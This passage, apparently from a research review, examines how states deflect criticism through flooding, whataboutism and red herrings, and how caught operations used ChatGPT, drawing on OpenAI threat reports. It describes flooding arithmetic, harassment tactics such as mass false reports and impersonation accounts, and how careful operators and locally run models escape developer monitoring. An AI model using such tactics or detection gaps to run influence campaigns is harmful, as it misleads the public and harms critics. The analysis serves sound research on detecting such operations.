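Some arithmetic gives an idea of how large a flood has to be. If a hashtag contains 100 genuine posts and 900 junk posts in random order, a reader who looks at ten has about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of seeing only junk. Readers see one genuine post on average, compared with ten without the flood.

If the platform removes 67% of the junk before the reader arrives, 297 of the remaining 397 posts are junk, or 75%, and the chance of seeing nothing genuine falls to about 5%. That 67% is about the proportion of all #GenocideGames tweets that had disappeared by the time researchers checked.

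The removal helps only readers who arrive after it. If half the readers arrive before it and half after, about 20% of them see nothing genuine. If nearly everyone looks on the first day and the platform acts a week later, the figure stays near 35%, however much junk the platform eventually deletes. The number of deleted posts is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform protected a discussion.

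Readers can also counter a flood by reading more posts. Someone who reads 30 posts instead of ten has only a 4% chance of missing every genuine one, even if the platform removes nothing. The operator would need about 1,400 junk posts to make someone who reads ten posts more likely than not to see only junk.

But platforms seldom show posts in random order, and ranking can matter more than the number of posts. In the table, the reader still sees ten posts, but the platform selects them in different ways. In the ranked cases, each of the ten is drawn independently, and some posts are more likely to be drawn than others.

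| What the platform does | Share of junk among posts shown | Chance of seeing no genuine post |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, nothing removed | 90% | 35% |
| Random order, 67% of junk removed in time | 75% | 5% |
| Each genuine post is ten times as likely to appear as each junk post | 47% | Under 0.1% |
| Each junk post is three times as likely to appear as each genuine post | 96% | 70% |
| Newest first, just after ten junk posts arrive | 100% | 100% |

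Most of the #GenocideGames accounts had no followers, so their posts would have ranked low in a list sorted by popularity, and even 900 posts might have achieved nothing. Ten well-timed posts would have been enough to fill the first screen of a list sorted by newest. A network that buys or fakes engagement can, however, exploit a popularity ranking.

### Making blame hard to assign

Governments can also encourage people to feel that nobody can know who is at fault. Russian television programmes and Telegram channels, such as War on Fakes, imitate independent fact-checkers and dismiss reports of Russian war crimes as fabrications. Calling a report fake is a denial, but it may also work as deflection by leading people to stop asking who is responsible.

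In autumn 2023, researchers showed 2,949 Russians a news story about either a missile attack in Ukraine or inflation in Russia. Some versions favoured the government and others criticised it. Some participants also read a post, styled as a fact-check, that called the story disinformation. These posts lowered the story's credibility by an average of 0.25 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The pro-government post about the missile attack had the largest effect, lowering credibility by 0.47 points, while the others lowered it by 0.16 to 0.24.

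The fact-checks did not clearly change how much people blamed Russia, Ukraine or the West for the war. They made people agree slightly more that the conflict was too complicated to identify a culprit, by 0.15 points on the same kind of scale. The change was concentrated among the government's critics, and reached 0.36 points among people critical of Putin. The researchers suggest that where blaming the government is risky, confusion gives critics an excuse not to do it, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

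The anti-government posts, which copied the style of a real independent fact-checker, had about the same effect on blame as the imitations of fact-checking. Contradictory claims may therefore create doubt no matter who makes them, and if so, honest corrections also create some doubt. The evidence is fairly weak because neither post about the missile attack had a statistically significant effect on blame by itself.

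The researchers also expected debunking to work less well on inflation stories, since Russians can check prices for themselves. Sobolev's results for economic threads are consistent with this, but the experiment found no clear average difference between debunking's effects on inflation stories and on war stories. Personal experience may make it harder to change the subject of a conversation without making people less likely to believe that a particular news story is fake.

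### Giving people someone else to blame

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Chinese state media blamed the United States for provoking the war by expanding NATO. For *The enemy behind the scenes*, Wang and Hsu (2025) surveyed 1,000 Chinese internet users in March 2022 and 500 of them again in November. Those who read the Xinhua news agency or the *People's Daily* more often in March blamed the United States more in November, even after the researchers accounted for how much respondents had blamed it in March. Those who blamed the United States more in March also became more supportive of Russia by November.

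Wang and Hsu found no sign that people who already supported Russia sought out news that agreed with them. Support for Russia in March did not predict more reading of state media in November. But this was a survey, not an experiment, so other factors could explain the results. General trust in the government, for example, could lead someone both to read state media and to adopt its views over time.

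Wang and Hsu conclude that the campaign successfully persuaded people, and they describe the separate effects as medium-sized by the standards of such surveys. In practical terms, the combined effect is tiny:

- Each step up in reading frequency, on a scale from 0 to 4, went with 0.10 points more blame for the United States, also on a scale from 0 to 4.
- Each extra point of blame went with 0.15 points more support for Russia, on a scale from 0 to 8.
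- Multiplying the two gives less than 0.02 points of extra support for each step in reading frequency.

Apart from this indirect route, reading state media had no detectable effect on support for Russia. The campaign may have had most of its effect before the first survey, in the third week of the war. In that survey, 84% of respondents already blamed the United States and 81% sided with Russia. Without a survey from before the invasion, nobody can say how much of that was due to propaganda.

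Blaming the United States seems to have had a larger effect on less nationalist people than on committed nationalists. Wang and Hsu think this is because the accusation was new to less nationalist people, while committed nationalists had little to learn from it.

Experiments on protest movements found larger effects. Governments facing protests often claim that a foreign power is behind them. For instance, in 2019 a Belgian minister said the intelligence services had told her that foreign powers were directing Greta Thunberg's climate protests. The services soon denied this. Such a claim is irrelevant to the climate, so it is a red herring as an answer to the protesters' demands, though it does bear on their sincerity.

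*Muddying the Waters* (Chow and Levin, 2024) described an imaginary 2025 protest to 2,563 Americans and 2,664 Canadians. In the scenario, about 5,000 people were trying to stop a pipeline that ran too close to a community's water supply. Some respondents read that there had been no foreign interference. Others read that their country's intelligence agencies were 75% or 100% certain that Russia, Saudi Arabia or Norway had paid or trained the protest's leaders.

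The accusation reduced support for government concessions by about 6 percentage points in both countries, and increased support for arresting the protesters by about 8 points in the United States and 11 in Canada. Norway's involvement did as much harm as Russia's. The effect did not clearly depend on whether the help was money or training, whether it came before or after the protests began, or whether an environmental group or an ethnic minority's organisation led the protests.

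The Canadians' explanations show the change of subject unusually directly. When asked whether the police should arrest the protesters, people who had not read the accusation of interference tended to write about the environment and the right to protest. Those who had read it were more likely to write about treason. One wrote that the protesters "should be treated as a foreign force". Both versions gave the same facts about the pipeline and the water supply.

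These conditions are close to ideal for the accuser, as they were in Chow and Levin's work on whataboutism. The accusation came from intelligence agencies, and nobody in the story denied it. A minister who made the same claim without evidence, and whose own intelligence services contradicted it, would probably persuade fewer people.

### Russian trolls and American opinions

Two studies of Russian trolls on American Twitter found little or no effect on opinions. Bail and colleagues (2020), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, surveyed 1,239 Democrats and Republicans in October and again in November 2017, and checked who had interacted with accounts run by the Internet Research Agency. Interacting with these accounts made no substantial difference to any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. Most people who interacted with them already had strong partisan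 views. But the study started a year after the presidential election and covered only a month.

Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Nature Communications*, combined surveys of about 1,500 Americans during the 2016 campaign with records of posts from the accounts those people followed. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

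These results are good evidence that the trolls did not convert large numbers of voters, but trolls may have effects other than changing opinions. On LiveJournal, people stopped talking about the war without taking up the government's themes. A researcher who only surveyed their opinions before and after could easily have found no change and concluded that the trolls had failed. To detect diversion, researchers have to measure what people read, search for and talk about.

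According to *Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media*, earlier research on the Internet Research Agency typically analysed only tweets with particular partisan slogans or keywords. That leaves out the agency's apolitical posts, which would be the obvious material for flooding.

Eady and colleagues' figures give a reason to doubt that the trolls flooded Americans' Twitter feeds. In the last month of the campaign, their respondents could have seen an average of about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The trolls therefore supplied less than 3% of the political material from these three groups, and an even smaller share of respondents' whole feeds, which is far too little to hide anything. The same number of posts could make more difference in a single hashtag or comment thread, where they have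 fewer posts to compete with.

Comparing people who saw troll posts with people who didn't would also miss any effect the trolls had by helping to push a story into the national news, because both groups would have heard the story. Detecting that effect would require a study of news coverage like Lewandowsky and colleagues', which would have the same difficulty separating the effect of the tweets from the effect of everything else that happened that day.

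## How have states used language models in operations that were caught?

The state operators whom AI developers have caught mostly used language models for office work, such as writing short comments, translating and polishing articles, and drafting progress reports for their superiors. Some were deflecting criticism, and in one Chinese case the operator wrote that the aim was to distract people. But most of what they posted was ordinary propaganda, and little of it attracted an audience. The fullest accounts come from OpenAI, which can read what users typed into ChatGPT but knows much less about what they did elsewhere.

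### What the Breakout Scale measures

OpenAI rates most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in 2020. Nimmo is now a principal investigator at OpenAI and writes some of its threat reports, according to CyberScoop, so the scale's inventor also helps to apply it. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the content spreads |
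|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform, in the community where it started |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform, but not both |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media publish it |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician repeats it or responds to it |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy or a call for violence |

The categories are based on where content appears, not how many people see it. An article on a regional news site can earn a 4 even if hardly anyone reads it, while tweets with hundreds of thousands of views may stay at 3. A high rating also isn't evidence that anyone was persuaded. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can only be assessed by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done otherwise, and no rating includes that comparison.

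The scale is a particularly poor measure of flooding. If a network filled a hashtag with so many posts that no reader could find the criticism in it, the operation would have succeeded completely. It would still score 1 if the posts stayed on one platform and nobody shared them. An operation with a low rating failed to spread its own material, but it may still have buried other people's.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a related complaint, that the scale only suits operations that need wide exposure. Its main example is a commercial service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025. The service used Anthropic's Claude models to run fake social media personas that promoted political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic concluded that such operations need to be judged partly on "relationship building and community integration". The personas reportedly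 responded to accusations of being bots with jokes. This was also deflection, because the jokes didn't address the accusation, but it protected the persona rather than a government. A persona that has made friends in a group might also be more persuasive when it later asks why everyone is singling out one country, but nobody has shown that this service used its personas that way.

None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, published in May 2024, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Later operations scored higher, mostly because they got their material into news outlets.

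### A plan to change the subject in Japan

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. Takaichi became prime minister later that month. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the six parts of the user's plan. The second column of the table compares each part with what Takaichi had said.

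| Part of the plan | How it relates to her criticism | In the later status report? |
|---|---|---|
| Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi | Attacks the critic | Yes |
| Criticise her stance on immigration, partly through e-mails from fake foreign residents | Comes close to whataboutism, since it suggests that she treats outsiders badly herself | Yes |
| Stir up complaints about the cost of living | Red herring | Yes |
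| Accuse her of far-right leanings | Attacks the critic | Yes |
| Stir up anger over American tariffs | Red herring | Yes |
| Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia | Addresses the criticism | No |

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to the status report, the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched several hashtags, one of which meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found that hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October.

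The tariff proposal is unusually direct evidence of motive. King and colleagues had to infer from the timing of posts that Zhanggong's commenters were meant to distract people, whereas this user wrote that Japan's relations with America should be used to distract from its relations with China. This is only one user's draft, and it doesn't show that other Chinese campaigns have the same aim.

The status report left out only one part, the only one that addressed Takaichi's criticism. The operators may have dropped it because they thought praising Inner Mongolia would remind Japanese readers of what she had said about it, which would fit the theory that replying to critics only keeps an argument going. But another team may have handled it, or the report's author may simply have left it out.

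Only someone who had seen the plan could have recognised the tariff posts as deflection. One image was about a "50% tariff shock" and included a complaint that American beef had taken over half of Japan's market, but it didn't mention Inner Mongolia. To a moderator or a Japanese farmer, it would have looked like an ordinary complaint about trade, apart from its Chinese headline. The first version of the hashtag was also in awkward Japanese, and a more idiomatic one appeared in November. By then, accounts using the hashtags were also attacking Takaichi in English for suggesting that Japan could offer military help if China attacked Taiwan.

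Hardly anyone saw the campaign's posts. By 28 November, the versions of its YouTube video that OpenAI found had at most four views each. The most popular image on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically had no likes, replies or reposts. These figures may leave out posts that were seen more widely, because platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, according to the user.

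### Making critics hard to find

The Takaichi campaign was a small part of what the user called "cyber special operations". The status reports that the user pasted into ChatGPT mentioned more than 100 tactics, including flooding conversations critical of the Communist Party with supportive or irrelevant content. According to the reports, 300 operators worked on such campaigns in the user's province, and other provinces had similar teams. Together, the operations supposedly used thousands of accounts across more than 300 foreign platforms.

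The reports also described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. The user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this, and a developer cannot monitor a model that someone else runs privately.

One unit reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. This is a very poor result for persuasion. It is less informative about flooding, although posts this unpopular probably hid little other content except where results appeared newest first.

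The operators seem to have had more success in turning platforms' rules against critics. Their campaign against Hui Bo, a critic with an account on X, supposedly worked like this:

1. They posted abusive replies to his tweets until he argued back.
2. They filed thousands of reports accusing his replies of breaking X's rules.
3. They created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the copies.

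When OpenAI checked on 29 November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up imitations rather than his account. X may have had other reasons for the restriction, and OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints against him were ever filed. If the user's description of the operation is true, a few dozen profiles made Hui harder to find, which tens of thousands of posts might not have done. The operation resembles the 2022 campaign in which operators apparently got Twitter to block the phrase "Chinese transnational policing". On Bluesky, someone created five imitations of Hui on a single day in December 2024. The user's reports described such accounts as a way to get onto the platform before the dissidents did.

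The clearest whataboutism in the case came from an account that replied nine times to a tweet in January 2025 by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, who had quoted a study by Safeguard Defenders. The replies included insults and accusations of spying. One showed Safeguard Defenders' founder beside an image of the killing of George Floyd, with a caption sarcastically calling America's protection of human rights perfect. In November, the same account posted five tweets with the anti-Takaichi hashtag, which helped OpenAI connect the campaigns.

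Many of the other tactics were harassment rather than deflection, because they were meant to stop people from criticising instead of drawing the audience's attention elsewhere. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, and to have posed as American immigration officials to warn another dissident about their public statements. They also forged documents from an American county court to try to get a platform to remove an account.

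Most of this comes from one person's reports on the work, and people who write such reports have reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI did find activity that matched several of the claims. For example, Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in 2023 that false notices of Jie's death were spreading. A website that published dissidents' personal information also matched one that OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024. This is the best-documented case of deflection that an AI developer has disclosed. ChatGPT was used to edit the reports, but the posts OpenAI found did not appear to come from it.

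### Filling comment sections

Writing short comments is the most obvious way to use a language model for flooding, and a marketing company in the Philippines tried it in early 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) identifies the company as Comm&Sense. The company used ChatGPT to analyse posts about Philippine politics, suggest themes for replies, and write large batches of comments of up to ten words each. The comments praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticised Vice President Sara Duterte. In its sales pitches, the company boasted of five TikTok channels promoting the president's agenda. OpenAI did not identify the client, so it is unclear whether anyone in government paid for the work.

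The company wrote in its prompts that it aimed to flood the comment sections on Facebook. It generated several hundred comments under one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN News, but the report received about 23,000. If 500 of those came from the company, they made up about 2%, and a reader who looked at ten comments at random would have had an 80% chance of seeing none of them. OpenAI named the operation "High Five" and put it in Category 2, a low rating that in this case is consistent with the company's failure to flood the comments.

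"Sneer Review", a Chinese operation in the same OpenAI report, had more success in a smaller space, the comments under a single TikTok video. One of its targets was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investment in the province of Balochistan. The operators posted a video falsely claiming that she had appeared in a pornographic film, and generated 220 comments for it in English and Urdu. The video displayed 199 comments, so the operators probably wrote most of them. The story was a red herring as well as a lie, because Baloch's private life has no bearing on Chinese investment. But the comments didn't bury any criticism, because there was none under the operators' own video.

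The rest of Sneer Review's output was closer to ordinary propaganda. The operators wrote dozens of Chinese comments attacking a Taiwanese game about resisting the Communist Party, then wrote an article reporting that the game faced a backlash. They also posted comments both for and against closing the American aid agency USAID. Their two TikTok videos received 25,000 likes. Assuming those likes came from real people, OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3.

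OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that did even less to answer criticism. In one, staff who probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills, attaching their comments to genuine news stories. Nobody had accused China of anything in that debate, so the campaign had no criticism to deflect. The other campaign produced cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators asked for pictures of Donald Trump only, with no images of China or Xi Jinping. Leaving China out of cartoons about its rivalry with the United States is selective, but that kind of omission is common in propaganda.

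The data-centre group came closer to deflection when it encouraged a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer now in the United States, to talk about America's "dark side". It wrote under invented identities, including Chinese students and mothers living in the United States. If the YouTuber usually talked about China, the group was trying to change the subject through a real person whom viewers already trusted. A platform would struggle to object to any resulting video, since everyone in it would be genuine. OpenAI considered the tactic new but did not report whether it worked.

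OpenAI's report placed the activity in Category 1, while CyberScoop reported ratings of 1 and 2 for the two campaigns. CyberScoop also noted that OpenAI is not neutral, because it has been raising money to build data centres in the United States. OpenAI had another stake because accounts connected to the tariff campaign had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. But its report did not blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres, and its low ratings don't suggest that it was exaggerating the threat.

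### Six tweets from one prompt

Rybar is a pro-Russian media network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In early 2026, OpenAI exposed a group of ChatGPT users linked to Rybar and named their operation "Fish Food". The users wrote for Rybar's own channels and also produced batches of comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to the network.

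In one of those batches, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI traced six of them to six different X accounts. Because the model and instructions were the same for all six, the batch is a small natural experiment in how much the account matters. The most viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of a machine to write the text.

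That is a sensible reading, but the comparison has limits. All six tweets came from a language model, so the experiment can't show whether human writing would have interested people more. The texts also differed, and the operators may have saved the best one for their biggest account. Follower counts don't fully explain the gap in views, because the larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one, but its tweet had at least 2,600 times as many views. X's ranking system may favour large accounts, other users may have shared the tweet, or that tweet may have been better.

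ChatGPT made the anti-Takaichi campaign's seventh tweet as easy to write as its first, but it didn't give the campaign an audience. A language model is more useful to an operator who already controls a large account than to one who starts with new accounts, as this campaign did, because nobody sees what the new accounts post.

Fish Food's content praised Russia and its allies, criticised Ukraine, and accused Western countries of foreign interference. The last theme can serve as whataboutism, since Russia often faces the same charge. In August 2025, the main user asked ChatGPT for comments promoting an article that accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova, where Russia was also accused of interfering. The same user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, and sketched campaigns with annual budgets of up to $600,000. The user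 was therefore proposing the kind of interference that the operation accused Western countries of. OpenAI found no sign that the African plans went ahead, and put the operation at the top of Category 3.

### Fake experts and real newsrooms

Operations that lacked large accounts did better when they published where someone else already had an audience. The operation that OpenAI called "No Bell", probably Russian, published articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he exists. The photograph used for him matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. The ChatGPT user who wrote for the operation received edits in Russian from a manager and sometimes asked ChatGPT for text without dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. Someone had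 removed the dashes from one article on a Ghanaian site and left it garbled.

Most of No Bell's articles were ordinary propaganda that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One accused Western leaders of aiming disinformation at South Africa, which was hypocritical, and was also whataboutism if readers had Russian disinformation in mind. The operation's most popular Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, but the articles put the operation at the low end of Category 4.

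"Trolling Stone" reached Category 4 in the same way. Its operators, some of them in Pakistan and working for hire, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. After the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* wrote about Rudnev, they attacked its journalism in comments under the magazine's posts about music. OpenAI did not attribute this operation to a government. The operation shows that private clients can buy the same services.

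OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a more elaborate front, the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as an "expert community" based in Israel. The institute claimed to include Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and it ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. An article about Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition", using a Russian word for traffic light, which showed that the text had been machine-translated from a Slavic language.

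The institute's reports on individual countries concentrated on critics of Russia's war in Ukraine, such as France and Germany. One claimed that France was being "sold off in parts". If this was meant as a reply to those critics, it is deflection, and by the definitions used here it is a red herring. Russia is accused of violating another country's sovereignty, and surrendering one's own to bankers is not a similar fault. ChatGPT wrote none of these reports. The operators used it mainly to write social media posts linking to the site. Most of the posts got few views, though some of the operators' Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category 3.

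### The first Category 5

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a Russian operation with a much wider reach, which worked in Latin America and mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation. OpenAI called it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly ran a think tank named the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre studied relations between India and Latin America and hired local researchers who apparently had no idea that Russians employed them. The centre produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). None of this deflects anything by itself, but a think tank with a record of honest work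 would be useful to anyone who later wanted to plant a story.

The operation received its rating because of a hoax in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as Lima's education authority and e-mailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian independence movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian newspaper reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

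Invoking Bandera in answer to criticism of Russia's invasion draws attention to the victim's politics, much as citing Protasevich's alleged far-right sympathies did after the Minsk arrests. The Lima event is better described as a smear that others could use for deflection later, since it did not reply to any particular criticism. It would also have survived a simple fact-check because the pupils really did hold the event, although the e-mail was fake.

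Other stunts were plain disinformation. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a fake recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

The rating applies to the whole operation, not to ChatGPT's contribution. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, as Antoniuk reports, but they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior. In those reports, they took credit for some events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims "cannot be taken at face value", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*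 (2026). The Category 5 rating does not depend on the operators' word, because the press coverage and the politician's response are public, but the evidence that they caused the school event comes partly from the operators themselves.

OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation at the same time. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. NPR named two others, Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can post. Darren Linvill told NPR that AI helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few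 years ago.

The same Iranian operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2. As with the Rybar tweets, the same people used the same model and got very different results depending on where the text appeared. The topic alone doesn't make the articles or comments deflection. An article criticising American conduct in the war would be deflection if it answered a charge against Iran, but it might equally be simply an accusation. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm but could not identify its client.

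By then OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations, and it observed that operations that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. This is plausible, but the ratings can't prove it, because Category 4 is defined by publication in mainstream media. An operation that places articles will therefore outrank one that doesn't, however few people read them. Reader numbers for the planted articles would be better evidence.

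### What developers can't see

OpenAI said its October cases resembled complex operations from before AI, with some tasks made easier. That may be true of the operations it caught, but those are not a random sample, because a developer sees only its own users. The No Bell writer also used Google's Gemini for pictures, and the operators in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), a Russian campaign aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom, made videos with other companies' tools. Lautman reports that outside investigators found invoices for both ChatGPT and Claude at Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's organisation. The investigators did not establish whether those subscriptions were connected to Dark Clark, although Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation.

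Reports from several developers would fill some of these gaps, and OpenAI has welcomed those by Google and Anthropic for that reason. Meta's tip about No Bell shows how one company can supply information that another lacks. But even together, company reports will not cover models that operators run on their own machines, where much of the work was done according to the Chinese status reports.

Developers also fail to catch some operations that use their models. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, acknowledges a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or part of an operation. Operators who reveal their purpose are therefore the most likely to be caught. Linvill said the Dark Clark staff's use of AI as a shortcut had helped to get them caught. Suppose 100 operations paste their plans and reports into ChatGPT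 and another 100 use it only for translation. If OpenAI caught 30 of the first group and three of the second, careless operations would appear ten times as common as careful ones in the published record, even though they are equally common.

The same problem probably affects which countries appear. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, so users there have to disguise their location and break its rules just by using its models. A contractor working for a Western government from an ordinary office would attract less suspicion. The Philippine case shows that OpenAI sometimes exposes operations in democracies, but the small number exposed is weak evidence of how many exist.

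It is harder to say whether the published record makes AI-assisted operations look too weak or too strong. Skilled operators may reach large audiences without being noticed, which would make the published cases weaker than the rest. But a campaign that gets into the news attracts investigators, and one that nobody sees may never be found, which would bias the record the other way. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

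Deflection is probably undercounted, because a developer that sees only a request for a complaint about American beef has no reason to connect it with human rights in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI could make that connection only because the user had also asked ChatGPT to help with the plan.

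## Do language models make deflection cheaper or more persuasive?

Language models make deflection cheaper to write, but writing was already one of the smallest costs of flooding. They are also persuasive, especially in long conversations, where leading models now outperform champion debaters. It is less clear how much this persuasiveness helps a government deflect criticism, because no published experiment seems to have tested model-written whataboutism or red herrings on people.

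### What a post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared paying people to write propaganda posts with paying them to review posts that a model has written. A writer who earns *w* dollars an hour and produces *L* posts in that time costs *w* / *L* per post. A reviewer gets through posts *s* times as fast, but only a share *p* of them is usable, and each costs *g* to generate. A usable post then costs

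(*w* / (*s* × *L*) + *g*) / *p*.

If the wage is $10 an hour, a person who writes ten posts an hour costs $1 per post. If a person instead reviews 100 generated posts an hour and three quarters are usable, the labor costs about 13 cents per usable post. Generating a post of about 30 words with GPT-4 cost a quarter of a cent at OpenAI's 2023 price, which adds about a third of a cent per usable post.

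Musser assumed that people can review posts two to ten times as fast as they can write them. He based this range on studies of programmers because nobody had measured it for propaganda. The table shows how much the speed matters if three quarters of the posts are usable. The last column uses 1,400 junk posts, which would give someone who reads ten posts at random an even chance of missing all 100 genuine ones.

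| Who produces the posts | Labour per usable post | Labour for 1,400 posts |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes 10 an hour | $1.00 | $1,400 |
| A person reviews 20 an hour | 67 cents | $933 |
| A person reviews 60 an hour | 22 cents | $311 |
| A person reviews 100 an hour | 13 cents | $187 |
| Nobody reviews them | None | None |

Generation costs so little that a model saves money whenever *s* × *p* is more than about 1. Averaging over his ranges, Musser estimated that a model starts to save money once a quarter of its output is usable. If three quarters were usable, an operator would save about $3 million on ten million posts, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

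That is a modest sum for a government, and some operators would save much less. Musser based his wage figures on reports about Russian trolls. In 2022, one Russian outfit paid between $1.41 and $2.78 an hour and expected 20 to 25 comments in that time, or roughly 6 to 14 cents a comment. A model can't save more than that per comment. The savings also matter more to a private contractor, who keeps them, than to a government office whose budget depends on the size of its staff.

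Prices for models of a given ability have fallen since 2023, but even free generation would save only a third of a cent of the roughly 14 cents in the example. The rest pays for the reviewer's time, so costs fall much further when models are good enough for operators to post their output unread.

Flooding may already have reached that point in 2023. Musser noted that a campaign meant only to distract could run without reviewers, since the quality of each post hardly matters. At GPT-4's 2023 price, the 1,400 posts in the table would have cost less than $4. If each account posted ten times, the operator would also need 140 accounts. The harassers of Vicky Xu seem to have paid at most fifty cents per account, and at that price the accounts would cost $70, about twenty times as much as the text. Platforms also remove accounts, so the operator has to keep buying more. Musser's calculation leaves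 accounts out, but he says that maintaining them often costs more than producing the content.

A paid writer isn't really the right comparison for a flood, because the accounts that filled #GenocideGames with romance and football in 2021 were largely automated, and copying old posts costs nothing. Identical posts are one of the main clues investigators use to connect accounts, and a language model can avoid them by making the same point a thousand times in different words. Musser treats this as an improvement in quality that his cost figures don't include.

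### A Russian site that switched to AI

The best field evidence comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, it copied articles from partisan sites such as The Gateway Pundit and from the Russian state outlet RT, replacing the original outlet's name with its own. On 20 September, it began publishing rewritten articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators evidently didn't read everything they published, because some articles included notes showing that the operators had used OpenAI's GPT-3 and told it to take a cynical tone about the US government and NATO.

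*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in an earlier period. The researchers chose that busier period for comparison because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch. They could not rule out that something else, such as the number of staff, changed at the same time.

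The increase is more likely to have come from having more material to use than from cheaper writing, since copying an article is almost free. Before the switch, the site needed articles that already had the right slant. Afterwards, it could take a mainstream report, or one in Russian, and have the model add the slant and translate it as needed. The operators also used AI to score articles, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

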